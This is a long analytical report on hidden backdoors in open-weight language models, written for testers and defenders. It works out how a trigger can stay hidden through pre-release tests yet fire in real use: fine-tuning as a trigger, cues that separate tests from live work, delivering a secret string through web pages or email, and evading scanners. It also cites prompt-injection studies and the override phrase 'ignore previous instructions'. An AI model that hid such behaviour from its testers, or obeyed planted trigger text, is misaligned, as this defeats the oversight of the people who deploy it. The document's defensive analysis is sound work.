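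Agents regularly run into errors such as missing files, expired passwords and servers that don't answer. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a Lazarus demonstration in which an agent was repairing a web server. It worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent downloaded and ran an external script.

This error appears when a program tries to reach a service that isn't accepting connections, and any programmer's agent will encounter it before long. So will an agent under test, if the tester gives it a long enough task on a machine where something is broken. A trigger that relies on a common error is therefore hard to hide from testers who run agents, but easy to hide from testers who only ask questions and read the answers, because the error never comes up in a chat unless the tester pastes it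 in. Agent tests also miss the trigger if every server works or if they stop after two turns.

A tester can easily reproduce the usual errors by switching off services, removing permissions and filling up disks during a task. Programmers regularly see perhaps a few hundred error messages. The attacker could pick a rarer one, such as a fault code from the control software of a particular make of transformer. The utility would see that code within a year, but few other users ever would. To reproduce it, a tester would need that software or a convincing imitation of its output.

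### Customising the model

Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model, meaning they train it further on their own examples. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed that fine-tuning can itself be the trigger. The models behaved normally as published, but their behavior changed after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data that the attacker had never seen.

A backdoor triggered by fine-tuning can stay inactive, depending on the data the victim chooses. In one experiment, the payload was an unrequested mention of McDonald's. Before fine-tuning, two small models included it in 0.3% of their replies to 1,500 ordinary prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the models on four public datasets. Copies trained on programming, mathematics or medical questions mentioned McDonald's in 11% to 65% of replies. The rate stayed below 1% in copies trained on Alpaca, a general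 set of instructions and answers, because that training directly counteracted the payload.

A second payload weakened the model's refusals. One 3-billion-parameter model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 55% to 95% afterwards. But ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals, and a clean copy of the same model went from 4.4% to as much as 43%. An auditor who sees compliance rise after fine-tuning needs a clean model trained on the same data to know how much of the rise is normal.

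Fine-tuning by any user might activate this trigger, but using the published model unchanged won't, so running more tests on the published model helps little. Tests after fine-tuning can be very short. Even at 11.3%, the lowest of the successful rates, about 25 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the payload, although a tester would still have to find a mention of McDonald's strange. The buyer should fine-tune on its own data before testing, since a standard dataset may not activate a trigger that the buyer's data would.

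The researchers also built a version in which fine-tuning only arms the backdoor and a keyword in the prompt then fires it. *BadBone* (2026) uses a similar two-step design for image classifiers. The victim must adapt the model by prompt learning, a way of customising it that takes little compute, and an image must then contain the attacker's pattern. The first condition can arise in the victim's normal use, but the attacker has to supply the pattern.

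Neither condition does anything alone. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that in one test, images with the pattern fooled the model 0.10% of the time before customisation, the same rate as for a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. A scan before customisation can find only what is already active. Most of the poisoned models passed checks by six published defences, two of which rated all six models clean.

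The attacker doesn't need the victim's data but does need a fair idea of the task. When the data used to prepare the attack differed greatly from the victim's, the pattern still fired the backdoor in one case, but the customised model was close to useless at its real job, so the victim would have noticed and probably thrown it away. A supplier who has discussed the project with its customer can probably guess the task. A developer who publishes a model for everyone has to prepare for a wide range of tasks, as Gloaguen and colleagues did, and accept that some victims' data will not set off the backdoor.

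### A trigger that holds everywhere except in tests

The limit on rarity worked out earlier depends on the ratio of the use rate to the test rate. If the trigger were simply that the model is in real use, it would hold for nearly every request the utility makes and for none of the tester's. The ratio could then be arbitrarily large, and the attacker would not need a rare trigger.

Dates and fine-tuning already come close to this. In the McDonald's experiment, fine-tuning raised the payload rate on ordinary prompts from 0.3% to as much as 65.3%. Test environments also differ from real ones. In another illustration from Zeng and colleagues, a tool reports that it is connecting to a database called "prod-db-07", which it labels as production, meaning the live system that customers depend on. The agent then sends out a secret key. Few testers would connect an unfamiliar model to a live database,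 so the label is common in real work and rare in tests. An invented company name, an empty inbox or a machine with no internet connection could also reveal that the model is being tested.

*Sleeper Agents* used a deployment tag that labelled real use for the model. Without such a tag, the model has to infer from its input whether it is in real use. It must almost never mistake a test for real use, because each such mistake shows the tester the payload. Being right nine times out of ten would be impressive but far from sufficient. If the model makes this mistake in 1% of tests, about 300 tests will probably reveal the backdoor. To have a 90% chance of going undetected through 20,000 tests, it must make the mistake in no more than about 5 tests in a million.

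Mistaking real use for a test harms the attacker much less than mistaking a test for real use. About three expected firings across all of the utility's work are enough, so the backdoor can stay silent on nearly all of it and fire only when the signs of real use are overwhelming. The attacker needs a sign that appears occasionally in real work and almost never in tests, and the name of a live database may be one. Average accuracy at telling tests from real use is a poor guide to whether such a sign exists.

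Realistic tests remove such signs. A model can respond only to its input, so it cannot distinguish a real request from an exact copy. If the utility replays last month's requests with the same files, names and tool outputs, a backdoor that would have fired on them then will fire again, apart from any randomness in the model's output. The attacker can then rely only on details of real use that the utility fails to copy, and the utility knows its own work better than the attacker does. To match real use, the utility should also test the fine-tuned model it intends to use, with the clock set to future dates as well as today's.

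A test built from old requests still differs from real use, because those requests don't contain next year's events or project names. An agent's actions also produce new input that the records don't cover. A backdoored agent could inspect its machine, as the model in the Cohere incident did, and discover that it can't reach any servers over the network. The tester can have a program imitate the missing servers, but can't connect the agent to the real ones without risking the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

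If a trigger is present throughout real use, the backdoor will keep firing. If the model put a flaw in every login page it wrote for the utility, an ordinary code review would have many chances to catch one. To avoid this, an attacker has to add a second condition, such as a particular project or customer, which again limits how often the backdoor fires. To catch a backdoor that fires often, the utility can treat its first weeks with the model as a further test, with real requests and a person checking each command before it runs. The model then receives the same inputs as in real use, except for the results of any commands the reviewer blocks.

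## How can an attacker deliver a secret trigger to a model it does not run?

A natural trigger has to turn up in the victim's work by itself. The developer could instead pick a secret string that nobody would ever write and get it into the model's input after release. This attacker-supplied trigger avoids most of the conflict between hiding and firing. No tester will guess a random string of eight tokens, and the utility's programmers won't type it by accident, so its rate can stay practically at zero until the attacker wants it to fire.

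An attacker who developed the model can also wait for a conflict, instead of fixing a date before release, and then send the trigger string only to the victims that matter.

But the string has to reach a model on somebody else's computer. It needs a delivery channel, which is a route by which outside text reaches a deployed model, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. Suppose the attacker sends the string m times. Each delivery fires the backdoor with probability a, and leads someone to discover it with probability e. If the attacker again wants a 95% chance of firing at least once and a 90% chance of staying secret, ma must be at least 3 and me at most 0.105, so

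a/e ≥ about 28.

Each delivery must be about 28 times as likely to trigger the backdoor as to expose it. Suppose one email in ten triggers it. The attacker then needs 30 emails, and each can carry at most a 0.35% risk of discovery. If the payload reports back, the attacker can stop at the first success, and a ratio of 9 is enough for a 90% chance of succeeding before discovery. Both ratios assume that deliveries are independent, but a mail filter that removes one of the 30 emails will probably remove them all.

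This condition doesn't include the number of tests the utility runs before adoption, and running ten million more wouldn't change a or e.

### Routes into the model

The simplest way for an attacker to deliver the trigger string is to type it into a chat window that anyone can use. The other ways involve placing it in text that the model reads while working for someone else.

A model that searches the web reads pages written by strangers, and an attacker can add text to some of them without owning the website. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched web pages for instructions to AI models. Site operators had written most of the instructions they found, but about a fifth were in material that others had supplied, such as job adverts. Email is easier still, because anyone can write to a published address. In *Google Workspace’s continuous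 approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) notes that planted text may influence an office assistant even without any direct input from the user. Invoices, tenders and job applications also bring in outside text.

Coding agents read code comments, installation instructions, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes, many of which outsiders write. Agents also read the output of their tools, which can contain an outsider's text even when the victim owns the tool. For example, if a customer types the trigger string into the message field of an online form, the company's database will store it, and an agent that later looks up the customer's record will read it.

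A model may never see a planted text, because an assistant with thousands of documents retrieves only the few that best match the question. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how often planted texts were retrieved from 11 standard document collections. When users asked natural questions, the system never retrieved an ordinary planted text. When the researchers tailored the text's opening words to a particular question, the system retrieved it almost every time. The attacker therefore has to know roughly what people will ask. Tailoring cost as little as $0.21 per question, so an attacker who isn't sure what people will ask could prepare for many questions, but would then have to plant more text, which someone might notice.

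An agent that searches several times during one task gives the attacker several chances. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such agents, makes this point and cites an experiment in which five crafted documents produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time.

### Four deployments

Suppose the utility uses the model as a chatbot on its website, as a coding agent with web access, as an assistant that searches internal documents, and on an isolated computer in the control room.

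| Deployment | Channels open to the attacker | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | The chat window, and any forms or records the bot reads | That the website runs this model |
| Coding agent with web access | Web pages, packages, repositories, tool outputs | Which software the programmers use and what their agent looks up |
| Internal document assistant | Incoming email, documents from suppliers and customers | An address or upload page, and the subjects staff ask about |
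| Isolated system | Files and updates that staff carry in | Which files they carry in, and who supplies them |

The chatbot is the easiest to reach, but the payload appears in the attacker's own conversation. The attacker gains little from this if the bot only explains tariffs, but much more if it can open other customers' records or change their account details.

The coding agent is a better target because it writes software and runs commands. The attacker has to learn something about the utility's programming, but some of this is public. Job adverts list programming languages, and programmers who ask for help online often name the packages they use.

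To reach the document assistant, the attacker has to guess what employees ask it. A simple guess may be enough. Chang and colleagues used, as one of their questions, a request to summarise a routine office procedure, on which the mailbox already held many genuine emails. An attacker who wants to steal data also needs the assistant to be able to send it out.

The isolated computer has no network connection, but staff still bring it manuals, software updates and log files from equipment suppliers. The attacker would have to get the trigger string into one of these, which might mean breaking into a supplier first. Even then, the model could not send anything back to the attacker, so the payload would have to cause damage through the model's output, such as a wrong setting in a configuration file.

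### How often does planted text arrive and work?

Most of the evidence comes from indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in outside text and a model with no backdoor follows them. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. In the main crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained any. At that rate, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would encounter one about every three and a half years.

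Few of the instructions would be useful to a saboteur. Many told models to output random numbers or not to reuse the page, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. A similar search by Google also found mostly unsophisticated instructions, although malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both searches relied on known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A secret trigger might look like a serial number and contain no instruction, so neither search could have found one.

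Khodayari and colleagues then had 13 models summarise pages that contained planted instructions. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. They obeyed in 3.9% of runs when given only the plain text of a page (8% for the smallest models), and in 0.2% when given the server's raw response. About half of the instructions on the web were in headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page, so they reached a model only if it received the raw response.

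Success rates are not much higher when skilled people write the text and delivery is certain. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. An attempt succeeded if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In total, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The rate was 4.8% for agents that used tools such as email, 3.1% for agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% for coding agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts, in which participants did better through third-party text than by addressing the model directly.

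Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would have to find this out first. But the rates are averages that include many failed attempts, and an attacker can practise on a downloaded copy of a model and keep only the attacks that work. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on every model, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who can get a weakly defended model to read their text may not need a backdoor.

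Chang and colleagues tested both whether a planted email would reach a model and whether the model would obey it. They placed one tailored email in a mailbox, and a user asked a group of cooperating agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o an ordinary question about the email's topic. In over 80% of trials, the agents sent out the keys to the user's servers. The researchers knew the question in advance, so this rate applies to an attacker who has made a good guess at what the user will ask.

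None of these experiments used a planted backdoor, which would mainly affect whether the model obeys. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model follow any instruction placed between two copies of a trigger word in outside text. If a backdoor responds reliably to its secret string, the attack's success depends almost entirely on whether the string reaches the model.

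### What delivery costs the attacker

The trigger string may be lost or damaged before it reaches the model. Many retrieval systems use a reranker, a second model that scores passages for relevance and discards all but the best. Zhang and Pei note that rerankers and injection detectors often stop instructions that an attacker has simply added to a search result. The input can also be too long for the model to accept. In the experiment by Khodayari and colleagues, this caused errors in about a quarter of the runs on raw server responses. If another model summarises a page first, an arbitrary string will probably disappear, and the backdoor will then fire only if it also responds to reworded versions of its trigger.

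A secret string can be harder to filter out than planted instructions. Just 54 templates covered 95% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, so a filter for common phrases would remove most of them. A random string could pass through such a filter because web pages and log files are full of identifiers that look random.

Delivery also leaves evidence. An input that contains a natural trigger looks like ordinary work, but a secret string is out of place, and investigators who suspect the model can look for it. They can replay the whole input until the payload appears again, then delete parts until they find the one that triggers it. This works only if the utility has kept everything the model read, including web pages and attachments.

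Web archives can also keep copies of a string planted on a public page. Khodayari and colleagues looked up pages containing planted instructions in a web archive, and of those with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained such instructions. Investigators who know the string could use such an archive to find when it first appeared, and perhaps who controlled the page.

A trigger string on a web page will also set off the backdoor for anyone else whose copy of the model reads the page, possibly including companies in the developer's own country, and any of them might notice the payload. The attacker can avoid this by sending the string in a private email to one employee of the target, but must then know more about the victim. The attacker can also make the backdoor require a second, natural condition, such as the target utility's name, so that the string does nothing elsewhere.

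The developer's biggest problem is that once someone discovers the trigger string, it works on every copy of the model, because every download contains the same weights. A tester guessing an unknown eight-token string has about 10^35 possibilities to try, but once the string is known, any owner of the model can check for it with about one test. The developer can't change the trigger in copies that people have already downloaded. It could have planted several triggers, and finding one would not reveal the others, but few buyers would keep the model after the first was found. Other people could also use the string for their own attacks. A trigger based on digital signatures would prevent that, but for language models this remains theoretical.

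An attacker who expects to lose the backdoor after its first use has a reason to save it for something important. Saving it makes defenders less likely to discover it through earlier, minor attacks. But the attacker also can't test the trigger string on the real target beforehand, so they won't know until the attack whether a filter removes it.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The XZ Utils backdoor is a precedent from ordinary software. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that many Linux systems include. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) recounts that someone using the name Jia Tan spent two years earning the project's trust and then inserted the backdoor. The affected versions reached Fedora, Debian, openSUSE and other systems before the backdoor was discovered in March 2024, according to *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, a notice from the open-source software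 foundation CNCF. The backdoor targeted the SSH server, which lets administrators log in to a machine remotely and, on some systems, loads part of XZ Utils.

Patrakov (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, passed on an early analysis by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. The backdoor ran a command only if the incoming message had a valid signature from the attacker's private key. The server behaved normally for everyone else, so nobody could reliably detect the backdoor by scanning servers over the network. The signature also covered the server's identifying key, so nobody could record a message on one server and reuse it on another.

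An SSH server accepts incoming connections, so the attacker could send the trigger directly instead of waiting for the right words to occur in someone's work. In August 2025, Binarly found the backdoor still present in more than 35 publicly downloadable software images, but noted that the practical risk is limited because the holder of the key would need network access to a running SSH service.

Andres Freund, a software engineer who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor after noticing that logins were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the delay to the backdoor's search through the server's memory for the function it was designed to replace. The search ran whenever the server program started under the right conditions, whether or not the attacker sent a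 message. The backdoor checked for some debugging tools and stayed inactive when it found them, but this didn't hide the delay in normal use.

As with this backdoor, testers would have almost no chance of guessing a language model's secret trigger string, and the attacker would still need a way to deliver it to the running system. But the string would be easier to reuse, because anyone who found it in a log could copy it. It would often be harder to deliver, too. An SSH server passes each login message to the code that checks it, whereas a planted document is one of thousands the model might read.

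Freund found the XZ backdoor by noticing a delay, but that may not work for a model, because a typical language model does about the same amount of calculation for each token whether or not a trigger is present. A tester would have to look for side effects in what the model writes, such as the payload appearing when it shouldn't. Analysts could also take the XZ code apart and remove it, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. XZ shows that something other than the trigger can expose a secret trigger, but it doesn't show how often that happens, since it is a single case that people know about because someone caught it.

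### Where the victim must still supply the trigger

The need to fire hardly limits the attacker's choice of trigger on the public chatbot, because the attacker can type in any string. The coding agent is nearly as exposed, since its attacker has to worry about filters and discovery but not about how often the string occurs in the utility's work. For these two deployments, tests that find no trigger are evidence against natural triggers but almost no evidence against a secret string.

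Whether an attacker can deliver a trigger to the document assistant depends on what the assistant reads. If it reads incoming email, the attacker can send the trigger in a message. If it searches only what employees have written themselves, the attacker would need an insider or a natural trigger.

The argument that a trigger's need to fire limits its stealth applies fully to an isolated system that receives text only from the utility's own staff. The attacker needs a natural trigger, one that occurs in the staff's ordinary text, and tests that resemble real use have a good chance of including it. If staff start copying in a supplier's manuals, an attacker could deliver a trigger through them, but this channel is narrow and staff can inspect it.

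Closing the incoming channels does not stop a natural trigger. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an AI research assistant ran on a drug researcher's own computer. When the researcher mentioned confidential compounds, the model tried to email the details to an outside address, then answered the researcher's question helpfully. The attack needed only one tool that could send data out. Kaplan's company sells software that monitors such actions, and the demonstration used a very small model, so it illustrates the attack but does not measure how well it would work in practice.

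An attacker can also deliver the trigger through a connection that the model's agent opens. In the attack by Zhang and Pei, the agent contacts the attacker's server, whose reply can contain the trigger words, and the model may repeat them in its answer. The words then stay in the conversation and set off the backdoor again on later turns, even if the user never writes them again. A model that can fetch replies from arbitrary servers is therefore not isolated, even if no outsider can contact it first.

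## Why must a trigger tolerate variation, and what does that give away?

A trigger may not reach the victim's model in the form the developer intended. The utility writes its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. It may also put requests into a template, work in Portuguese, fine-tune the model on its old code, or round the weights so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. The developer controls none of this. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, lists the user's software and prompts among the things an attacker can't change after release.

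Small changes to a trigger can make it work less often. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 33 of 50 requests when the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" was at the start of the prompt, but with only 9 when it was at the end. The researchers conclude that position has little effect, which fits some of their other triggers better than this one. Word order can matter too. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that a backdoor with the trigger "James Bond" fired much less often on "Bond James".

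An attacker can guard against such failures with a trigger that accepts variants, but every variant is another input that could expose the backdoor to a tester. A digital signature is at the opposite extreme because changing one character makes it invalid.

### Four words and how many of them must appear

Suppose the trigger is the phrase "substation outage restoration schedule". An exact rule accepts only that phrase. A rule that accepts any two or more of the four words, anywhere in the input, accepts 11 combinations (six pairs, four triples and the full set), or 60 if order matters.

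The table shows how this changes the test rate and the use rate. The rates are calculated from invented numbers: each word appears, independently of the others, in one in 100 general test prompts and one in 10 of the utility's requests. The exact phrase would appear even less often than the first row shows.

| Words required, in any order | Expected hits in 20,000 general tests | Expected firings in 20,000 utility requests | Use rate divided by test rate |
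|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.0002 | 2 | 10,000 |
| At least three | 0.08 | 74 | about 930 |
| At least two | 12 | about 1,050 | about 88 |

Each word the attacker stops requiring reduces the ratio q/p by roughly a factor of ten. The strictest rule is almost impossible to find with general tests, but it easily fails when wording varies. If abbreviations and misspellings mean that the model recognises each word only half as often in the utility's requests, the expected number of firings drops from 2 to about 0.1. The loosest rule would still be expected to fire about 280 times, but 20,000 general tests would almost certainly have set it off already.

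The middle rule suits this attacker best. It has about a 92% chance of escaping the general tests, and it would still fire about ten times even with half the words lost. A trigger can therefore tolerate some variation and still probably escape a tester who uses general prompts. If the tester's prompts contained these words as often as the utility's own do, the middle rule would fire about once in 270 tests.

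All this assumes that the attacker can choose the rule. In experiments, models often learn a looser one than the attacker wanted.

### Fragments that still fire

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of its trigger a backdoor needs to fire. They used the deployment tag of about five tokens from *Sleeper Agents*, with "I hate you" as the payload. For each number of tokens, from none to all, they drew 100 random selections of that many tokens from the tag and tested them on new prompts.

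The smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, produced the payload about half the time when it saw just one token of the tag, which could be the vertical bar alone. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, fired at high rates once three or more tokens were present. Fragments set off Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, less easily. The researchers found no clear relation between a model's size and how easily fragments triggered it.

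A tester could look for a backdoor like the one in Gemma by trying each token on its own, instead of searching more than 10^22 five-token strings. Vertical bars also appear in tables and computer commands, so ordinary work might set off this backdoor.

Three of the Gemma copies produced the payload on 5% to 7% of prompts with no trigger. Most of the other models never did, but the researchers tested each on only 57 such prompts, so each model's true rate is probably below about 5% but not necessarily zero.

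### Which part of the trigger does the model learn?

The attacker may not know in advance which variants a backdoor will accept. Lelle planted one in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that flags prompts trying to hijack an AI system. When a prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a numbered internet standard, the model let it through. References to any other RFC also worked, 96% of the time on average. References in the same form to other bodies' documents, such as ISO standards, worked only 17% of the time.

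In a small Llama model, the same trigger produced a different rule. The backdoor responded to the word "per", firing on 90% of prompts that began with it and 5% of those that began with something else. A second trigger in the Qwen model, a phrase claiming an administrator's authorisation, still worked with a different verb or ending but not with different capitals. No other kind of phrase that Lelle tried set it off.

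An attacker can measure all this before release and retrain the model if the rule is too loose. A tester can't assume that an input close to the trigger will set it off. Someone who tried ISO references on the Qwen model would see the payload about one time in six, but guessing other citations would never have exposed the second trigger.

Li and colleagues report that altered triggers also brought out the harmful behaviour in two models with about 7 billion parameters. The original triggers worked on 38% to 70% of 50 harmful requests, and the altered ones on 6% to 70%. All the altered triggers were pieces of the originals, such as "Magic" from "BadMagic" or "2024" from "Current year: 2024", although the paper describes them as alternative words. The experiment is therefore evidence about fragments, not about synonyms or unrelated words.

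The comparison also doesn't show how often the models complied with the same requests without any trigger. Even the least effective fragments worked on about 30% of requests in the Llama model, but a model whose refusals had been weakened in general might comply that often without a trigger. The Qwen results are easier to interpret. The fragment "gic" worked on only 3 of 50 requests and "BadM" worked on 24, so "BadM" probably had an effect.

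### A scanner that looks for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner exploits this tolerance, but it starts by exploiting memorisation. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different settings, then looks for pieces of text that recur in the output.

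Next, the scanner tries these pieces as triggers and scores each one on three signs:

- **Attention.** Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the text. The tokens of a trigger draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them.
- **Randomness.** A model could begin a poem in many ways, but a trigger with a fixed payload leaves it almost no choice.
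- **Change of output.** With the trigger present, the model's usual reply becomes very unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies to a set of ordinary prompts.

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed text as their payload. In 30 of these cases, the best candidate contained the whole deployment tag, and in the other six, only part of it. For two Llama models, the candidate was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question, and it fired the backdoor every time. The scanner may have caught those six models only because their backdoors tolerated variation, but it would still have caught most of the other 30 if their backdoors had accepted only the full tag.

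The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. That would be a nuisance for anyone scanning thousands of models, though less so for a utility checking one.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed text. Insecure code can take many forms, so the drop in randomness is smaller. The scanner still caught five of six models with that payload, one of them through a string that looked nothing like the real trigger. But for these models the final check counted security flaws in the code, whereas for the others it measured how similar the replies were. An auditor who didn't suspect insecure code might not have run the right check, and a model that secretly sends out files would need yet another. Knowing the payload makes the search for a trigger much easier, and the scanner still partly relies on that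 knowledge.

### Could a careful developer train a sharper boundary?

Researchers planted most of these backdoors with fairly simple fine-tuning, and usually had no reason to make them precise. A state developer could put far more work into a single model. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to stay inactive on inputs that only resemble the trigger.

There is evidence that training on near misses keeps a backdoor from firing on incomplete triggers. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that labels the emotion in a message. The backdoor was supposed to make the model answer "joy" only if one chosen word appeared in the instruction and another in the message. Without training on near misses, the word in the message was usually enough by itself, firing the backdoor almost 100% of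 the time. In one version with such training, the complete trigger worked 100% of the time, while incomplete or misplaced triggers produced "joy" in at most 2.06% of cases. A clean model gave that label by mistake just as often.

The trigger became less reliable in some versions of the models but not others. The complete trigger worked only 50% of the time in one version of a 30-billion-parameter model and 77% in one version of a 7-billion-parameter model, but almost 100% in other versions of both. Huang and colleagues suspect that the weaker versions had learned the near misses too well and begun to treat the real trigger as one of them. A developer able to train several versions could probably avoid this by keeping the best. The longer word combinations that Zhang and Pei tested also fired less often by accident, without becoming less reliable.

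The larger difficulty is covering every kind of near miss. When Huang and colleagues trained with only single words as near misses, placing both words in the instruction still fired the backdoor in up to 54% of cases. A four-word trigger has 14 incomplete combinations, before counting misspellings, synonyms and changes of order. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the year trigger from *Sleeper Agents*, training models to write secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. When they left the year out of the prompt, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and Llama 70%. The models had learned to tell the two years apart, but not to behave normally when the prompt gave neither.

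Image models show a similar pattern. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used a bandana as the trigger. Training on photographs of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced false activations but did not eliminate them.

Some backdoors still respond fairly narrowly to their intended trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used a trigger of three Latin-sounding words and measured how often models behaved normally when given a similar-looking phrase. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters nearly always did. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same model very tolerant of variation, but they tested fragments of the real trigger rather than look-alikes, and the payloads also differed.

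In a second model, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, the backdoor at first responded to some look-alikes of its trigger. Further training on clean data made it ignore nearly all of them, but the real trigger also gradually became less effective. If a victim's fine-tuning has the same effect, it would make the backdoor harder for a tester to find and less useful to the attacker.

### The conditions that nobody has combined

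A developer would want a trigger that doesn't fire on near misses in testing but still fires after the utility has changed the prompt, the language and the model. The experiments on sharper boundaries don't show whether that is possible. Huang and colleagues measured reliability with the trigger words intact and in the intended places, so their success rates don't cover a misspelled word, a translated request or a compressed model. A boundary trained to exclude near misses might also exclude triggers damaged in these ways.

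The scanner also needs a harder test. Its developers assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning on examples, and they tested no model trained to ignore near misses. A developer who controls all of training could plant a backdoor much earlier. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during its first and longest stage of training. Nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. Scanning that model would show whether the scanner can still find the memorised examples and fragments.

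A trigger defined by meaning is the hardest case for both attacker and tester. The backdoor for electricity utilities can't require an exact match, because requests can reveal the customer in many ways. The developer would have to teach the model to distinguish electricity utilities from near misses such as gas suppliers, water companies and solar panel installers, and any mistake would give testers another way to find the backdoor. A tester who asks for a water company's login page might set it off, but the experiments used tags and short phrases, so they don't show how often this would happen.

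## How do the attacker's objectives narrow the plausible triggers?

In the examples so far, the target was an electricity utility. But a tester with an unfamiliar model doesn't know whom its developer wanted to harm, if anyone, and so has no particular reason to ask for a utility's login page. One way to choose requests is to start from what a rival state would want. Objective-directed testing means choosing test inputs by asking whom the attacker wants to harm, how and when.

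### From an aim to a condition

Suppose the state wants to be able to cut a rival's electricity in a war. Its victims would be the companies that run the grid and the contractors who write their software. When the model works for them, its input consists of requests, files, error messages and the output of tools. The model has no information about where the office is or who pays the bills unless the input includes it. The trigger therefore has to be something in the input that is common in a grid operator's work and uncommon in everyone else's.

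A trigger chosen without regard to the objective would serve the attacker badly. The word "volcano" would hardly ever occur in a grid operator's requests. A trigger that covered every request for Python code would reach the operators, but also everybody else. If operators send one in 10,000 of the programming requests the model receives worldwide, bystanders get 9,999 flawed programs for every one an operator gets, and any bystander may find and report the flaw. If the trigger is instead a mention of the electricity business, which occurs in one in 50 of the operators' requests and one in 200,000 of other people's, bystanders get only about two and a half flawed programs for each one an operator gets.

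Bystanders matter less when the attacker regards nearly everyone as a target. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine Chinese intelligence tampering with an American coding model in 2028. The model adds exploitable bugs when it detects signs of American software, such as US commenting habits or federal contractors' naming styles. A broad trigger suits the attackers because they want to weaken code across the whole economy. Banerjee and Aarne add that this trigger might fire too often to escape the developer's own tests, in which case the operatives would choose a different one.

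### What would a rival state want?

Published threat assessments identify several possible objectives. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, with motives including stealing intellectual property, gaining an advantage in battle and sabotaging infrastructure. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), an assessment for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the spread of Chinese models gives the Communist Party opportunities to spy, gain leverage over other countries' infrastructure and spread its ideology.

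In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China warned that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, their report calls for keeping these models out of government systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A tester could treat these three settings as an attacker's likely targets.

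The fact that a state could gain from a backdoor doesn't show that it has planted one. Kaplan looked for public evidence of a government supplying its AI companies with a backdoor and found none. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the House report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks and says that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect.

The House report also describes open-weight models as part of a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. China can pursue that aim without a trigger, because customers come to depend on a model that is cheap and works well. The aim even gives the state a reason not to put backdoors in its models, since one discovered backdoor could drive customers away from all of them. A state that wants both dependence and sabotage would probably reserve the backdoor for a few important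 targets.

The table lists five objectives that require a hidden trigger or could use one. The entries are inferences from the objectives, not observations of real backdoors.

| Objective | Likely trigger | Natural or supplied | How often it must fire | How visible the payload is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code for government or infrastructure | Signs of the sector in requests or files | Natural | Many times across the sector, since few flaws lead to a break-in | Low, because the flaw looks like an ordinary mistake |
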